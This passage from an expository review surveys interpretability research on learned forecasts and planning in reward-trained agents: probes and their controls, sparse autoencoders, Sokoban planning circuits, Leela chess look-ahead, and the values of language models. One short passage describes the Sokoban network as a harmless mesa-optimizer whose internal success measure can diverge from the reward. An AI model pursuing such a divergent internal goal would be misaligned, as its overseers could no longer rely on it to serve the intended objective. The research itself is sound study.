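| Raw-input probe | Train the same probe on the network's input | The input already gives the answer away |
| Random baseline | Train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, or measure how an untrained probe does | The network's design, or chance, accounts for the result |
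| New settings | Test the probe on levels or layouts absent from its training data | The probe has memorised particular scenes |
| Intervention | Alter the representation and check an effect on behaviour predicted in advance | The network contains the information but does not use it |

The random baseline is especially important in Pong. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Pong agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights, so that only the later layers learned. Of three identically trained agents, two reached expert level, winning by more than 18 points on average in games to 21, and the third won by 14. Random layers therefore pass on nearly everything an agent needs to play well, and finding value in a Pong agent's trained image layers means little unless the probe does better there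 than on random ones. An excellent probe score also does not require a rich forecast. Another of Norton's agents had only three active neurons in its first trained layer, yet Norton reports an R² of 0.993 for value prediction, where 1 is a perfect fit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar warnings. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the paper's own example, a probe on a language model with random weights classified film reviews as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy.

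Probe accuracy also depends on how common each answer is. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, uses the measure

recovery = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If one answer is correct 60% of the time, a probe with 80% accuracy has a recovery of 0.5. Allchin also used a control task to check that the probe was not learning patterns of its own. In such a task the labels are arbitrary, so a probe that still does well is probably memorising.

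### Sparse autoencoders

A supervised probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to list a network's concepts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations, x, from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A standard version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ,

where x̂ is the rebuilt version, the z's are the strengths of the features, which cannot be negative, and λ sets how strongly the training discourages active features. Researchers then look at what activates each feature and give it a name.

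*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to an agent that puts objects of different shapes into buckets, and compares the features with concepts such as "selected shape" and "selected bucket". The autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's action preferences, which made action-related features more likely to appear. Those features describe the agent's current choice and are not evidence that it predicts later outcomes.

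Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the method finds real features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two tests, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although the rebuilt activations captured about 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. They also trained autoencoders on language models with some parts fixed at or near random values. These did nearly as well as normal autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from untrained language models can also get high interpretability scores.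 A convincing label such as "reward ahead" is therefore a hypothesis, and even a successful edit is not enough to show that the autoencoder has found one of the network's own concepts.

Comparing an edit with edits to randomly chosen features helps show whether its effect is specific to the features edited. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes such a comparison for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The researchers set selected features to zero while the robot worked and measured how often it still succeeded. In one part of a robot model, removing any one of the top three features sharply reduced success. They concluded that this part was sensitive to changes in general, and that the result did not link the features to particular events.

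### Interventions

Allchin intervened on agents whose task was to end a string of 0s and 1s with 101. The agent chose about half the digits and the rest were random, so it had to keep track of how much of the pattern was already in place. A probe could read this from the network. Allchin then shifted the activations toward a different state and checked whether the agent switched to the digit that suited the new state. It did so in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for a random shift of the same size. In two of the runs, the shift along the probe's direction did no better than the random one, so a state that a probe can read does not always affect the agent's choices.

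Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a Procgen agent trained to find cheese in a maze. They found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer were active at the cheese's position. When they replaced these activations with ones from another maze, the agent's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must have had other ways to track it.

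Such backup routes make negative results hard to interpret, because an agent may behave the same after researchers remove one representation of information it uses. Positive results can also mislead if an edit creates activations that never occur in normal play. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that several incompatible explanations of the same network can pass the same intervention tests, and recommends more targeted interventions to distinguish them.

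The maze edits are good evidence that the agent uses the cheese's current position, but they don't show that it uses a prediction. To show that a Pong agent uses a prediction, researchers would have to change the network's representation of where the ball will arrive, without changing its representation of where the ball is now, and see the paddle move to the new arrival point.

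## Do agents trained without a model of the world learn to plan?

The best evidence that a model-free agent can plan comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Researchers have found planned routes inside a network that plays it, and when they edited those routes, the agent followed the edited versions. They have also traced much of the computation that produces the routes. The evidence for other agents and tasks is much weaker.

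### Why Sokoban rewards foresight

A Sokoban player walks around a grid of floor and wall squares and pushes boxes onto targets. The usual research version has an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it but can never pull one, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level impossible to finish, and this may not be obvious right away, for example if a box blocks the only corridor to another box.

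The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 points for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and 0.01 points for each step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point quickly but can prevent the agent from earning the 10 points for finishing. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well on new ones by remembering old solutions.

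Guez and colleagues designed a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, for such puzzles. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours. One pass through the layers is a *tick*. Most later studies use a version with three layers that runs three ticks before each move and carries its memory over from one move to the next. The network has no component that simulates or searches through moves, and Guez and colleagues trained it with an ordinary actor–critic method.

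After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and a network with memory but no board-like layout solved 74%. I2A, an agent with a built-in model for simulating futures, solved 84%. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

### What extra thinking time does

Guez and colleagues then held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so that the network could keep computing while the board stayed the same. The agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The network without the board-like layout did not improve.

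The gain doesn't prove that the agent plans. Information in a DRC travels mostly between neighboring squares, so even a simple rule that depends on distant parts of the board could need several ticks to work.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC of the same design and studied the effect of giving it extra computation steps. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16. On the levels that the agent solved only with extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them. The extra steps apparently helped the agent avoid taking an early reward that made the level unsolvable.

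The agent also sometimes walked in a small loop and returned to where it had started without touching a box. Each step of the loop costs reward, so this looks like a flaw. The researchers suspected that the agent was gaining time to compute, and several results support them:

- Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, when a plan would still be incomplete.
- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
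- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they trained new agents that could stand still at a lower cost than moving, the agents replaced many of the looping steps with standing still.

Training had therefore taught the agent to accept a small loss now for a better result later. Finding out what it computes during that time requires examining the network's internals.

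### Reading a plan from each square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of new levels. Its discount factor was 0.97, which gives a horizon of about 33 steps, and a typical training level takes about 30 steps to solve. They guessed that a plan in this game would consist of facts about individual squares, and they trained linear probes to predict two of them:

- from which direction the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
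- in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each probe had five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Its only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for a square. The correct answer depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers could label the positions in a game only after the game ended.

"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so Bush and colleagues scored the probes with the macro F1, which measures how well a probe detects each answer and weights all five answers equally. Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped probes on the raw board a lot but hardly helped probes on the memory. The network had evidently already gathered the relevant information and stored it at the right square.

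They also tested a rival hypothesis, that the network stores a timed list of actions such as "left in one step, up in two steps". Probes for the action at each of the next ten steps did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though the action probes had access to a whole layer. So the plan is more like a map with arrows than a schedule, because it specifies where things will go and leaves the timing mostly to be worked out on the way.

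A similar probe of the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

### How the plan develops

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels to watch a plan form, which gave the network 15 extra ticks with an unchanged board. Over those ticks, the probes became more accurate at predicting what the agent would later do. If the network had just looked up a stored answer for each board, we would not expect this steady improvement.

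The researchers also drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board. In some levels a chain of arrows grew forward from a box, and in others it grew backward from a target. Often several chains grew at the same time. Computer scientists call a search that works from both ends *bidirectional*, and it can be much faster than searching from the start alone.

Some plans changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it to push it sideways or reached another box beyond it. Over the next few ticks, the arrows for that route disappeared, and arrows for a longer route that worked replaced them. Plans also adapted when the researchers added or removed walls mid-game, which never happened in training. These are individual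 examples, mostly from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't establish how often the network corrects itself this way.

The probes' accuracy also rose at about the same time in training as the agent began to benefit from thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately tended to solve more additional levels when given five extra steps to think.

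### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent uses its plan, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route.

A linear probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each of its five answers. Adding the weights for "left" to a square's memory, g, pushes that square toward a reading of "left":

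g′ = g + w.

The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of a similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
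|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly affect behaviour in the predicted way. Random weights did better than one might expect, possibly because any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it, and their results varied enormously from one set to another. The strongest result is therefore for boxes in layer 3, where the probe's weights worked four times out of five and random weights almost never worked.

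These were simple levels built for the purpose. On hard levels from the standard collection, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise way of editing the agent's memory to try to change the direction of a single move. They succeeded in 49% of cases when editing a box's direction, but in only 7% when editing the agent's own. Many of the failed box edits would have pushed a box somewhere useless, such as against a wall it would later have to leave. When they counted an edit as successful if at least one safe alternative direction worked, the success rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

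Once the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. This is what one would expect from an agent that keeps checking its plan against the board, though it makes the intervention look weaker. It also suggests that the agent mainly plans where the boxes need to go and works out its own steps from that.

### How the network builds a route

Probes can locate a plan without explaining what produced it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of the DRC from the 2024 study. A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers that each of the DRC's three layers stores for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, directly store future movements. For example, one is strongly active on every square from which a box will move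 right.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. This lets the network represent two boxes crossing the same square at different times and in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second movement until the first is finished, and then a short-term channel holds it. So the network keeps track of some of the order of movements, but not exactly when each will happen.

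The layers update the channels with *kernels*, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new activation from nearby squares. The researchers identified kernels that carry out four steps:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on the squares beside them.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen the route by a square or so at a time. If a box could move right from one square, they activate "right" on the next square along. One set works forward from boxes and another backward from targets. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
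3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route from growing through them. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along the route, erasing a dead end step by step so that another route can take its place.
4. **Choosing.** When two short-term channels propose different directions for a box on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

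The researchers tested the last step in a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. After they deleted the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

They also wiped the stored contents of chosen channels at every step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference arises because there are more path channels, but wiping a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%.

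Editing the path channels directly also worked better than editing through probes. The success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own movements and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the earlier probes had also picked up channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers predict how to improve the network. The agent had trained only on small boards, and long routes faded before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40 × 40 board. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks they had trained from different random starting weights.

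### Does the network evaluate its plans?

The Sokoban agent clearly forms plans and acts on them. It is less clear whether the agent also evaluates them. The two studies from FAR.AI, the research organisation where Taufeeque works, give different impressions on this point.

In 2024 the team looked for a stored value for each candidate plan and found none. They also found no link between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

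The mechanism they found in 2025 may explain why a search for such values would fail. The network compares routes square by square, through the strength of the path channels. But negative activations, which mark moves that would fail, depend on a prediction of the move's outcome. The extension kernels also contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a push will take a box. Nobody designed that model or trained the network to predict the next board.

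This evaluation is crude compared with an estimate of return. The path channels do not subtract the penalty for each step, so a longer route is not rated lower. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes only because that route connects box and target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer route. They describe the network as a harmless example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, with an internal measure of success that can differ from the reward.

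On this evidence, the agent plans in the sense used here, because it discards routes it predicts will have bad consequences and acts on the rest. Someone who reserves "planning" for agents that compare whole plans by total expected reward could reasonably disagree.

The account of the network is also incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they only conjecture that the critic computes its value by counting the squares on active routes. If they are right, the critic's single number comes from a detailed plan, and nobody could have known this from the number alone.

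### Other networks and other games

The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban. Its memory has the same grid layout as the board, and its kernels pass information between neighbouring squares, just as boxes move from one square to the next. A network with a different structure might solve the game another way.

Bush and colleagues made preliminary checks on three other networks. A DRC with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% of new levels, and giving it five thinking steps helped it solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels. A DRC with nine layers and one tick solved 94.2% of new levels, and the thinking steps helped it solve 5.3% more of the medium levels. Using probes, the researchers found both kinds of planned movement in both networks. Edits changed the behaviour of both networks, though they had to be four times as strong in the nine-layer one.

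The third was a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network, with 24 blocks and no memory between moves. Its plans for the boxes became more readable up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the agent up to about the sixteenth. This is consistent with planning where the boxes should go before planning how the agent should move. Edits worked very well in the first block. Planning in this game doesn't seem to require recurrence, because a deep network can refine a plan from block to block within a single move. But the ResNet also processes the board as a grid, so it only partly tests a more general design.

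Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues report only early probing results, from a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, another grid-based game. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. In ForageWorld, for example, researchers have not shown that agents compare routes or outcomes before setting off. The mechanism has limits even within Sokoban. In 2024 the FAR.AI team adapted its DRC to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved those up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upward, however long it had to compute.

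Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, later used the Sokoban finding to test AI systems that do research. They gave teams of language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The teams worked in a shared environment called Station, without internet access or the original study's results. Du and Chung had divided those results into 11 findings, and the teams recovered 8.33 on average. The teams were better at finding representations with probes than at explaining or editing the plans, and they missed the bidirectional search.

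This gives some reassurance that other investigators would reach the main conclusions from the same materials, but it is weak as a replication. Chung also worked on the original study, which may have been in the language models' training data. Recall cannot fully explain the result, since another research system using the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings. But the experiment used the same game and a trained agent from the same line of work, so it provides no evidence about whether other agents plan.

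### Must a capable agent have a model of its world?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues might extend the conclusion beyond Sokoban. If an outsider can recover a model of the world from the choices of any sufficiently general agent, then an agent trained without a model would still need to learn one to become that general.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things that researchers call *world models*. Richens and colleagues use the term for an estimate, with a known maximum error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to every other state. The robot vacuum cleaner's map of where it is now doesn't meet this definition.

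The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. It also assumes that the agent can see the world's full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent must accept goals made up of several subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and must achieve some minimum success rate on them relative to the best possible agent. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

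The corridor example shows how the bets in the proof reveal a probability. Suppose the floor is slippery and a step forward from B reaches C only 70% of the time. The agent can walk back and try again, and it must choose one of two goals for its next ten attempts, to succeed at most k times or to succeed more than k times. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, so at k = 6 a perfect agent picks "more than six". The chance of at most seven is 62%, so at k = 7 it switches to "at most seven". An observer can infer from this switch that the probability of a successful step is roughly between 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow that range. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, which widens it.

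The theorem does not apply to an agent with only one-step goals, because such an agent never has to compare probabilities in this way. To reach C from B in one step, it needs to know only that stepping forward is the best action. It will make the same choice whether the step works 70% or 90% of the time, so its choice does not reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues proved this by describing an agent that is optimal for all one-step goals whatever the probabilities are. Even with longer goals, an imperfect agent can do well without learning about very rare events, so its model of the world may have gaps.

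The theorem's guarantee holds only for agents that perform well on every relevant goal, which real agents rarely do. The researchers therefore trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This world was tiny, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a large modern agent.

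Even an agent that meets the conditions may never use the model. A table listing the right action for every goal and every possible history would meet them without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown that an agent plans with its model, but they argue that the information must be somewhere in the agent, which gives interpretability researchers a reason to look for it. That conclusion is fair for agents that meet the conditions. But an agent must already have information about probabilities to choose well between the bets in the proof, and few agents train on anything like those bets.

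The Sokoban agent does not meet the proof's conditions. It has one fixed goal, so an observer cannot offer it a choice of bets. The proof also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so that the agent can return and repeat the same action many times. Sokoban breaks this assumption because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Cifuentes extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The extension still assumes that the agent can always return to earlier states, so it does not cover Sokoban either.

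## Does a chess network look ahead before any search?

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, but the network can choose a move without search, in a single pass through its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot playing this way reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs. Because the bot runs no search, any looking ahead has to happen inside the network.

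### Learning from a search

The network has one shared body and two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head estimates how likely the player is to win, draw or lose. The training data come from games that the program plays against itself, using *Monte Carlo tree search* to choose every move. Each round of the search starts from the current position and follows, at every branch, the move with the highest

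Q + cP √(ΣN) / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average value of the positions reached through that move, P is the policy head's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves from the same position, and c sets how much the search explores. When a round reaches a new position, the value head estimates the game's result, and the search averages that estimate into Q for each move along the way. A move therefore gets many visits if the policy head favours it or if it leads to positions that the value head rates highly.

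The policy head learns to imitate those visits. If 600 of 800 rounds began with the same move, training pushes the policy head's probability for that move toward 0.75. The value head learns to predict the final result of the game.

"Reward-trained" is an imprecise label for this network. If the reward is the result of the game, only the value head learns from it directly. The policy head learns to copy a search that relies on the value head, so the reward affects it indirectly. The link to reward is even less direct in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, because its developers trained it on search results from an earlier network. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes the design of Leela's newer networks, calls a similar procedure "distilling a search-augmented version of one model into another".

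Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent about what reward alone can produce, because Leela was trained on the results of a search that had already looked ahead. The Sokoban agent was never shown a plan. Leela's network could have compressed the search into its weights either by storing evaluations of familiar patterns or by learning to do some of the looking ahead itself.

### Traces of a later move

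To tell these apart, Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but that were difficult for a much smaller network, and in which the opponent's best reply was obvious.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, something about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

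Leela's network stores a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change them for one square at a time. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board, a technique called *activation patching*.

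In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so this drop would take a probability from 50% to 13%.) For comparison, the researchers patched the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

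An *attention head* is a part of a layer that passes information between squares. One of Leela's 360 heads, L12H12, often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single number that controls this link to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

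Other heads each handle one type of piece, linking squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In longer puzzles, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the strongest evidence from the experiments, because the network seems to use moves the piece could make from a square it has not reached yet.

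A probe predicted the landing square of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, using Leela's activations and the landing square of the first move. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

These results cover only sharp positions that Leela gets right. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the rest, most of the effects were much weaker, and the special link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other links combined. The results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares different lines, as planning requires.

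### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated these tests on longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, seems to be about as far as the network looks ahead. Patching that move's landing square had a small effect, and the probe for the move did only slightly better than it did on a random network.

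How much a later move's landing square matters depends on the position. It matters a lot if the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, but little if the player recaptures on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found this pattern for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. L12H12 is most important when the line ends in checkmate, and a neighbouring head contributes more when it doesn't.

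Cruz also looked for positions where Leela rated two first moves about equally, each with its own continuation. Strict filters reduced four million puzzles to 609. Patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to play the other line's first move. Its choice therefore depends on later squares in both lines, not just one.

This does not show that Leela plans. The network might recognise two familiar tactical patterns, each covering a first move and a follow-up square, and score them separately. Damaging one pattern would then favour the other without the network predicting what happens in either. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

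The same doubt applies to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a newer Leela network. Lin, Jin and colleagues split the network's activations into features, using methods related to sparse autoencoders. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The two lists overlapped by 7% on average, so the network appears to work on candidate moves in parallel. But the policy head calculates a move's score from only its starting and landing squares, which encourages this separation whether or not the network predicts any consequences.

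### Solutions that disappear

A network that looks ahead correctly can still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this by reading a move choice from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. For each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed what remained to the policy head, a technique called the *logit lens*. The choices made sense as chess. Early layers tended to choose captures, middle layers tended to choose checks, and playing strength rose with layer depth.

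In many puzzles, however, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but dropped in rank in later layers. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using essentially the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move.

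In the puzzles with forgotten moves, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice and almost half end in checkmate. In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one that gives no check and captures nothing.

The earlier tests gave similar results on these positions, which is evidence against the idea that look-ahead fails in them. The third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, and so did the link in L12H12. These effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability and so had less room to fall. The probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

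Sandmann and colleagues suspected a preference for safe play. To measure it, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which score things like king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated the expected change in a term,

Σ π(m) × [c(after move m) − c(before)],

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m and c is the term's score. In the late layers, the preferred moves did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and less to attack.

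They then used ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that made the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

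A forecast can therefore be accurate without deciding the action. Someone who read the winning continuation from the middle of this network would judge the position correctly but mispredict Leela's move. In Sokoban, editing the agent's plan usually changed what it did. Here, the look-ahead affects the probability of the correct move, but a competing preference outweighs it.

### Other explanations

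The network may have ranked some correct moves first without looking ahead. Early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the forgotten solutions begin with one, so a layer could pick the right move for that reason alone. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they cut the link in L12H12, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other link. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. Look-ahead therefore supports many of these solutions, and possibly more than the figures indicate, since the information can travel by other routes, but nobody has shown that it produced all 8,648.

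Steering may also have helped by making the network more aggressive, since aggressive moves often solve puzzles even when the network hasn't already found the answer. This did happen to some extent, as the same steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. But it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, which suggests that having a solution to restore made a difference. Steering in random directions helped much less. A preference for checks and captures doesn't fully explain the effect either, because the terms for threats and the opponent's king improved results more than their association with such moves would predict.

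The network's mistake more likely comes from a preference that works well in ordinary games but does harm in some rare positions than from copying an error in the training search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and made it the first choice in 99.4% of cases, so training on these positions would have pushed the policy head toward the solution. The last layer is useful overall, since removing it lowers the network's playing strength by about 600 rating points.

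Lin and colleagues found something similar in their newer network. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly preferred a pawn capture. When they switched off a feature that detected a White pawn unrelated to the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network was giving too much weight to defence. This result comes from a single position, but they reached it by a different method. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, although they tested the causes in only one.

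### Do the two heads disagree?

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head chose. This seems to suggest that one half of the network knows the answer while the other ignores it. But the comparison uses two new positions, each with a move already played. At the puzzle position itself, the value head is pessimistic too:

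| Average or median per puzzle | Solved | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Policy head's probability for the correct move (median) | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Training search's visits to the correct move (mean) | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Value head's chance of a win before the move (mean) | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Value head's chance of a win after the correct move (mean) | 88.6% | 75.6% |

The value head's estimate before the move largely agrees with the policy head's move probabilities for the same position. Weighting the chance of winning after each legal move by the policy head's probability for that move gives an average of 23.0% for forgotten puzzles, close to the value head's 21.6% in the table. Both heads miss a win that the layers beneath them partly represent.

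The value head's estimate of 21.6% is still too low as a forecast of the games it learned from. A search chose the moves in those games and would nearly always have found the solution, so the true chance of winning should be much nearer the 75.6% that the value head gives one move later.

A program can use that later estimate by trying each legal move and choosing the one with the best value. Jenner and colleagues note that this plays better than the policy head alone, and Leela's full search extends the same idea. With a budget of eight positions, the search solves 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it solves 99.1%. The last layer's move probabilities slow this recovery. When Sandmann and colleagues used the probabilities from the layer before it, the search solved 75.3% of the forgotten puzzles with the same budget of eight. Search doesn't correct every misjudgment, though.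 Opponents have lured Go programs that use search into positions the programs misjudge, and beaten them.

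## Do language models trained with reward anticipate success?

A chess network has a value head that estimates the result of the game. A language model in ordinary use outputs only text, so researchers have to look for an estimate of its own success in its activations or in a critic trained alongside it.

### The value of a half-written answer

A language model writes one token at a time. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. For a maths problem with a known solution, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and it arrives only at the end. With γ = 1, the value of a half-written answer is then a probability:

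V(text so far) = P(final answer is correct | text so far, and the same model continues).

Anyone who can run the model can estimate the value of a partial answer by having the model finish it many times. Suppose that after the first paragraph of a solution, 12 of 16 continuations are correct, so the value is about 0.75. The model then writes a second paragraph with a sign error, and only 2 of 16 continuations from there are correct, so the value is about 0.125. The TD error across the second paragraph is −0.625. A stronger model might correct the error more often, in which case the same text would have a higher value for that model.

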